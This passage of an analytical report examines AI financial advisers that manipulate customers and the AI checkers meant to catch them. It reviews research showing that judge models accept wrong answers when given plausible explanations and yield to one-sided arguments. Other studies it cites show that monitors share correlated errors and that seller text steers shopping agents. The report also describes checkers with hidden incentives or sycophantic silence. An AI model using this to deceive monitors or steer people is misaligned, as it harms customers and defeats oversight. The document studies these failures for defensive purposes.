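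The difficult part is deciding what to test. The code's definition of harmful manipulation refers to the "strategic distortion of human behaviour". The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) considers this wording too abstract and wants the code to name concrete threats, such as personalised political advertisements and fake voice calls that discourage people from voting. According to ALLAI (2025), companies must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at its third meeting, a taskforce of companies that signed the code was still discussing how to define realistic scenarios. Companies therefore had a duty to assess manipulation before they had agreed on how to test for it.

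The code is also limited to the underlying model and doesn't cover everything built with it. A developer could assess its model thoroughly and never see the instruction to promote Fund C that a bank adds later.

### What developers' own frameworks cover

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary.

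In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite choices about persuasion. In April, OpenAI removed it from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it would address the risk in other ways, including investigating misuse and banning political campaigning with its products. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company's later experiments on more than 10,000 people show one way to collect evidence on whether a model reaches such a threshold.

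Google DeepMind's approach at least requires the company to test for manipulation before it becomes severe. Its weakness is that commercial steering can add up to a lot of harm even when each instance is small. An adviser that costs each of a million customers $100 does $100 million of harm, though no single conversation looks severe. Under OpenAI's approach, the company can respond to this kind of misuse, but only after somebody notices it.

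The law, the code and the companies' frameworks do not measure how many people a deployed system steers into choices they would not otherwise have made. Testing what a model can do under instructions does not provide that number, and neither does prohibiting certain techniques. A bank whose system is instructed to promote Fund C could measure the effect directly by removing that instruction for a random half of its customers and comparing how many in each half buy the fund. With 1,000 customers in each half, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. An auditor would have to confirm that the bank had removed the instruction. The comparison would miss the effect of any preference for Fund C that the model learned in training, because both halves would be talking to the same model.

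## When the intermediary is itself an AI

An auditor that holds hundreds of conversations with the bank's adviser will probably use a language model to read them, and a warning model is already a language model. Only an AI checker is cheap and fast enough to cover every conversation. But the adviser may be able to mislead the checker just as it misleads the customer, and the checker may have goals of its own.

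### Looking for the wrong thing

Many automated checkers look for manipulative tactics. To test whether the tactics they detect correspond to effects on people, Shen and colleagues collected 1,035 conversations in which British and American participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The model had a hidden incentive that could harm the user in some conversations, one meant to benefit the user in others, and none in the rest. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

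The team then had GPT-4o rate every conversation on nine measures from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation with how far the person's belief moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14. This fits the DeepMind experiments, where a model that used manipulative tactics three times as often was no more effective on policy questions.

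The test was hard for any detector because it counted movement in either direction, and people's ratings vary by chance, which weakens every correlation. Still, a customer can't use a checker that counts tactics to find out how much the adviser is influencing her.

Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each participant's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. Predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the typical error (the root mean square) was 20 to 22 points. Predicting the average change every time, without using the conversations, would have been almost as accurate, because the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Adding the participant's personality and demographic details didn't consistently help.

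The paper calls the models systematically miscalibrated because, on average, GPT-4o predicted too little change and Llama and Gemini predicted too much. These biases were all below 3 points, so the errors about individual people matter more. The models are now old, and newer ones might predict better.

### Checkers that give way to an argument

A warning model has to read the adviser's arguments, which may convince it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI judges that can read images and text. Each judge saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answers the same and varied only the accompanying explanation.

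| | No explanation | Plain explanation | Deliberately persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 57.6% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Correct answers accepted | 76.7% | 87.4% | 87.4% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers. With a different mix of answers, it would have risen. A plain explanation adds 12.7 points to the acceptance of wrong answers and 10.7 to that of correct ones, so the two effects cancel when

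share wrong × 12.7 = (1 − share wrong) × 10.7

share wrong = 10.7 / 23.4 ≈ 46%

If fewer than 46% of the adviser's recommendations were bad, a checker that behaved like these judges would become more accurate overall while letting through more of the bad ones. A bank that reported only accuracy would hide that increase. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not accept more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

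The skill of the persuader also matters. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and AI judges in 20 configurations decided the cases. Sides were assigned at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if skill made no difference. The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

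The cases have no agreed answer and a judge should respond to a better argument, so these figures are not error rates. But the order in which the two sides appear should not affect the decision, and reversing it changed the outcome in 11% to 58% of trials. The 58% came from GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, a small model that was also among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill, probably because it couldn't tell the arguments apart.

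A warning model usually receives only the adviser's side. Suttle and Lillis tested a similar situation by giving each judge a single argument against the decision it had reached alone. The large commercial models changed their decision in 7% to 19% of trials, while every open model did so in at least 72%. This is a concern for small warning models that run on the customer's own computer. One of them did well in the warden simulations, but the persuaders there weren't trying to convince the warden.

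How the argument reaches the checker can also affect how often the checker changes its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% to 18% of trials when it read the opposing argument afresh, and in 55% to 66% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 did the opposite, changing its decision more often when it read the argument afresh. A developer would have to test which arrangement makes its own checker harder to sway.

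### Text that influences AI agents

Some customers will let an AI agent choose for them. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 23% of consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. A seller can then influence the choice through the product description, without talking to the customer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes this kind of steering as well documented. Telling an agent to ignore irrelevant features is only a partial defence. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), shopping agents favoured products in certain positions on the page, and telling them to ignore position reduced this effect but did not remove it.

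In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) searched over six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy for signs that sellers' text is already changing to suit AI readers. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people.

They first had GPT-5 mini decide whether to select or pass over each listing. They then trained a smaller model to predict that decision from the listing's text, and measured how much the text improved on guessing. They balanced the two decisions, so the most that a text could contribute was 1 bit, the information in one fair coin toss. Listings from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 contributed 0.645 bits, and later ones 0.143 bits more. That is roughly equivalent to raising the probability that the smaller model gave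 to the correct decision from 78% to 86%:

2^−(1 − 0.645) ≈ 0.78

2^−(1 − 0.788) ≈ 0.86

In a matching study with people, the newer listings were no more informative than the old ones (a change of −0.015 bits, 95% interval −0.044 to 0.014). Having an AI rewrite the old listings raised the machine's figure by only 0.018 bits, so AI-polished prose doesn't explain the increase. A general change over time doesn't explain it either, because drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no comparable increase.

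Frey and Ethayarajh call this large-scale evidence that mecha-nudging is already happening. That is true by their definition, but it is easy to misread. The measure shows that the AI's decisions became more predictable from the text, and a listing can be predictable because the AI reliably rejects it. The data also can't show that sellers intended this, and some may have copied successful competitors.

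So giving a checker the fund's fact sheet may not be enough for the bank customer. The company that pays the adviser may also have written the fact sheet, and text that looks neutral to the customer could still affect how the checker reads it.

### Errors in common

A bank might try to make up for one checker's weaknesses by adding another. Suppose each checker misses 30% of the adviser's manipulative conversations. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But if one checker's misses make the other's more likely, the joint rate depends on the correlation r between their errors:

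both miss = 0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both checkers miss is 0.09 + 0.105 = 19.5%. The second checker then prevents 10.5 percentage points of misses, half the 21 points an independent one would prevent.

Correlations near 0.5 are realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for instance on whether the first implied the second. The models' error rates were 28% to 36%, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent judges:

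9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in about 9% of cases.

More capable models can be more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies.

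| Judges | Average accuracy | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models, which come from different companies, made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' errors become more similar as their abilities improve. The evidence is mixed on whether using a model from another company reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, while Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation among Google's models as among leading models from different companies.

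A different kind of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make judgements, and the language models also made nearly all the confident errors that one of the purpose-built models made.

None of these studies measured whether checkers miss the same manipulation. Their results apply most directly to an adviser that sincerely misreads Fund C's charges, because a checker built on a similar model may well make the same mistake. If the adviser understands the charges and deliberately pushes Fund C anyway, the danger is that it may share the checker's blind spots, which could make it easier to produce arguments the checker will accept.

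### A trusted adviser is also a persuader

A checker that works well gains influence over the customer. In the warden experiment, short private notes changed about a third of the decisions in manipulative conversations, and whoever controls such notes could use them to sell something. Participants in the study by Shen and colleagues thought they were getting ordinary advice on a question they had chosen, and a warning model with a hidden incentive would look just as ordinary.

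Suppose a free app promises to protect bank customers from pushy advisers, and its owner earns a fee on Fund A. The app warns about pressure when an adviser recommends other funds, but often gives no warning when the adviser pushes Fund A. Every warning could be accurate, yet customers better suited to another fund still end up in Fund A. They have good reason to trust the app because it has caught real manipulation.

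The customer can't detect this from her own conversation, but an auditor could, by giving the app the same sales pitches with only the name of the fund changed and comparing how often it objects for each fund.

A checker can also steer people without a hidden goal. The warden sometimes talked people out of good decisions because it mistook honest persistence for manipulation. A sycophantic checker might instead stay silent because the customer has already said she likes Fund C.

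### Does every checker need a checker?

The customer needs a checker because she can't tell whether the adviser is steering her. But the checker is another AI system whose goals and mistakes she can't see, so the reason for checking the adviser also applies to the checker, and to any system that checks the checker. The chain either goes on forever or ends with a system that nobody has checked.

The customer can tolerate this regress if the remaining risk is small, since she doesn't need certainty. If three checkers each independently missed 30% of manipulative conversations, together they would miss 2.7%, and she could reasonably stop there. The difficulty is that checkers share errors. Nine independent judges with a 30% error rate would all be wrong about once in 50,000 cases, but Kohli's nine were all wrong in 51 of 1,000 cases. Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping,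 so a good reply to the regress has to offer a checker that makes different errors or one whose work the customer can verify.

**Weaker but independent models.** Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Suppose a leading model with an 8% error rate is paired with a second model, and the customer sees a warning if either objects. Suppose also that both models err as often on honest advice as on bad advice. With the correlations from the study, the results would be as follows.

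| Partner | Bad advice that both miss | Honest advice that triggers a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (8% errors) | 4.8% | 11% |
| A small open model (34% errors) | 3.6% | 38% |

The weaker partner catches slightly more bad advice but causes more than three times as many false alarms, which is a bad tradeoff when most advisers are honest. Having models vote doesn't clearly solve this. In one of the study's tests, a panel of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models in the table above. In another test, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Small models are also easier to persuade. A weak model is probably more useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely than for warning customers directly.

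**Human judges.** People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. By Kohli's measure, human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But independent errors help only if each judge is reasonably accurate. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two legal arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, and about 90 agreements would be expected by chance. Ordinary people also often fail to notice when an AI is lying to them.

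Human reviewers can estimate the checker's error rate without reading every conversation or relying on another model. If they examine 300 of its decisions at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This works only if the reviewers can recognise mistakes and the checker behaves the same way when nobody is reviewing it.

A checker with a narrow, well-defined job is easier to test, but it can be persuaded even when it is good at the job. In a test by Cai and colleagues, judges answered a set of easy questions correctly 93% of the time on their own, but persuasive explanations cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. In another test, telling judges to answer the question themselves before judging raised that share by 13% compared with explanations alone, but the effect of such instructions varied between models.

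It would be safer to keep the adviser's arguments away from the checker. The checker could receive only the name of the recommended fund, the fact sheets and what the customer has said she wants. The judges in the experiment would have lost little without the explanations, which did not clearly help them tell right from wrong. A financial checker might lose more. If the adviser recommends Fund C because it is the only one without oil companies, and the fact sheets don't mention this, the checker would object to a recommendation that suits the customer.

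A checker's work is easier to verify when it tests the adviser's factual claims than when it tries to work out what the adviser wants. Working out motives means interpreting the adviser's words, and nobody can easily verify the interpretation. But if the checker tests a claim that Fund C returned 2.8% a year over the last decade, the customer can repeat the calculation herself or have ordinary software do it. For claims like this, she doesn't have to trust the checker's motives or judgement, so she doesn't need another checker to vet the first.

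The figures still have to come from somewhere other than the seller's own text, such as a regulator's register. A checker could also mislead her by reporting only the facts that favour Fund A. For standard products, a public rule could make this harder by requiring every checker to show the charges and ten-year returns of all the available funds. She could not use such a list to decide whether to invest at all or pay off her debts first, because that depends on her income, her plans and how much risk she can bear. If a checker advised her on that decision, she would have to trust it as she would the bank's adviser.
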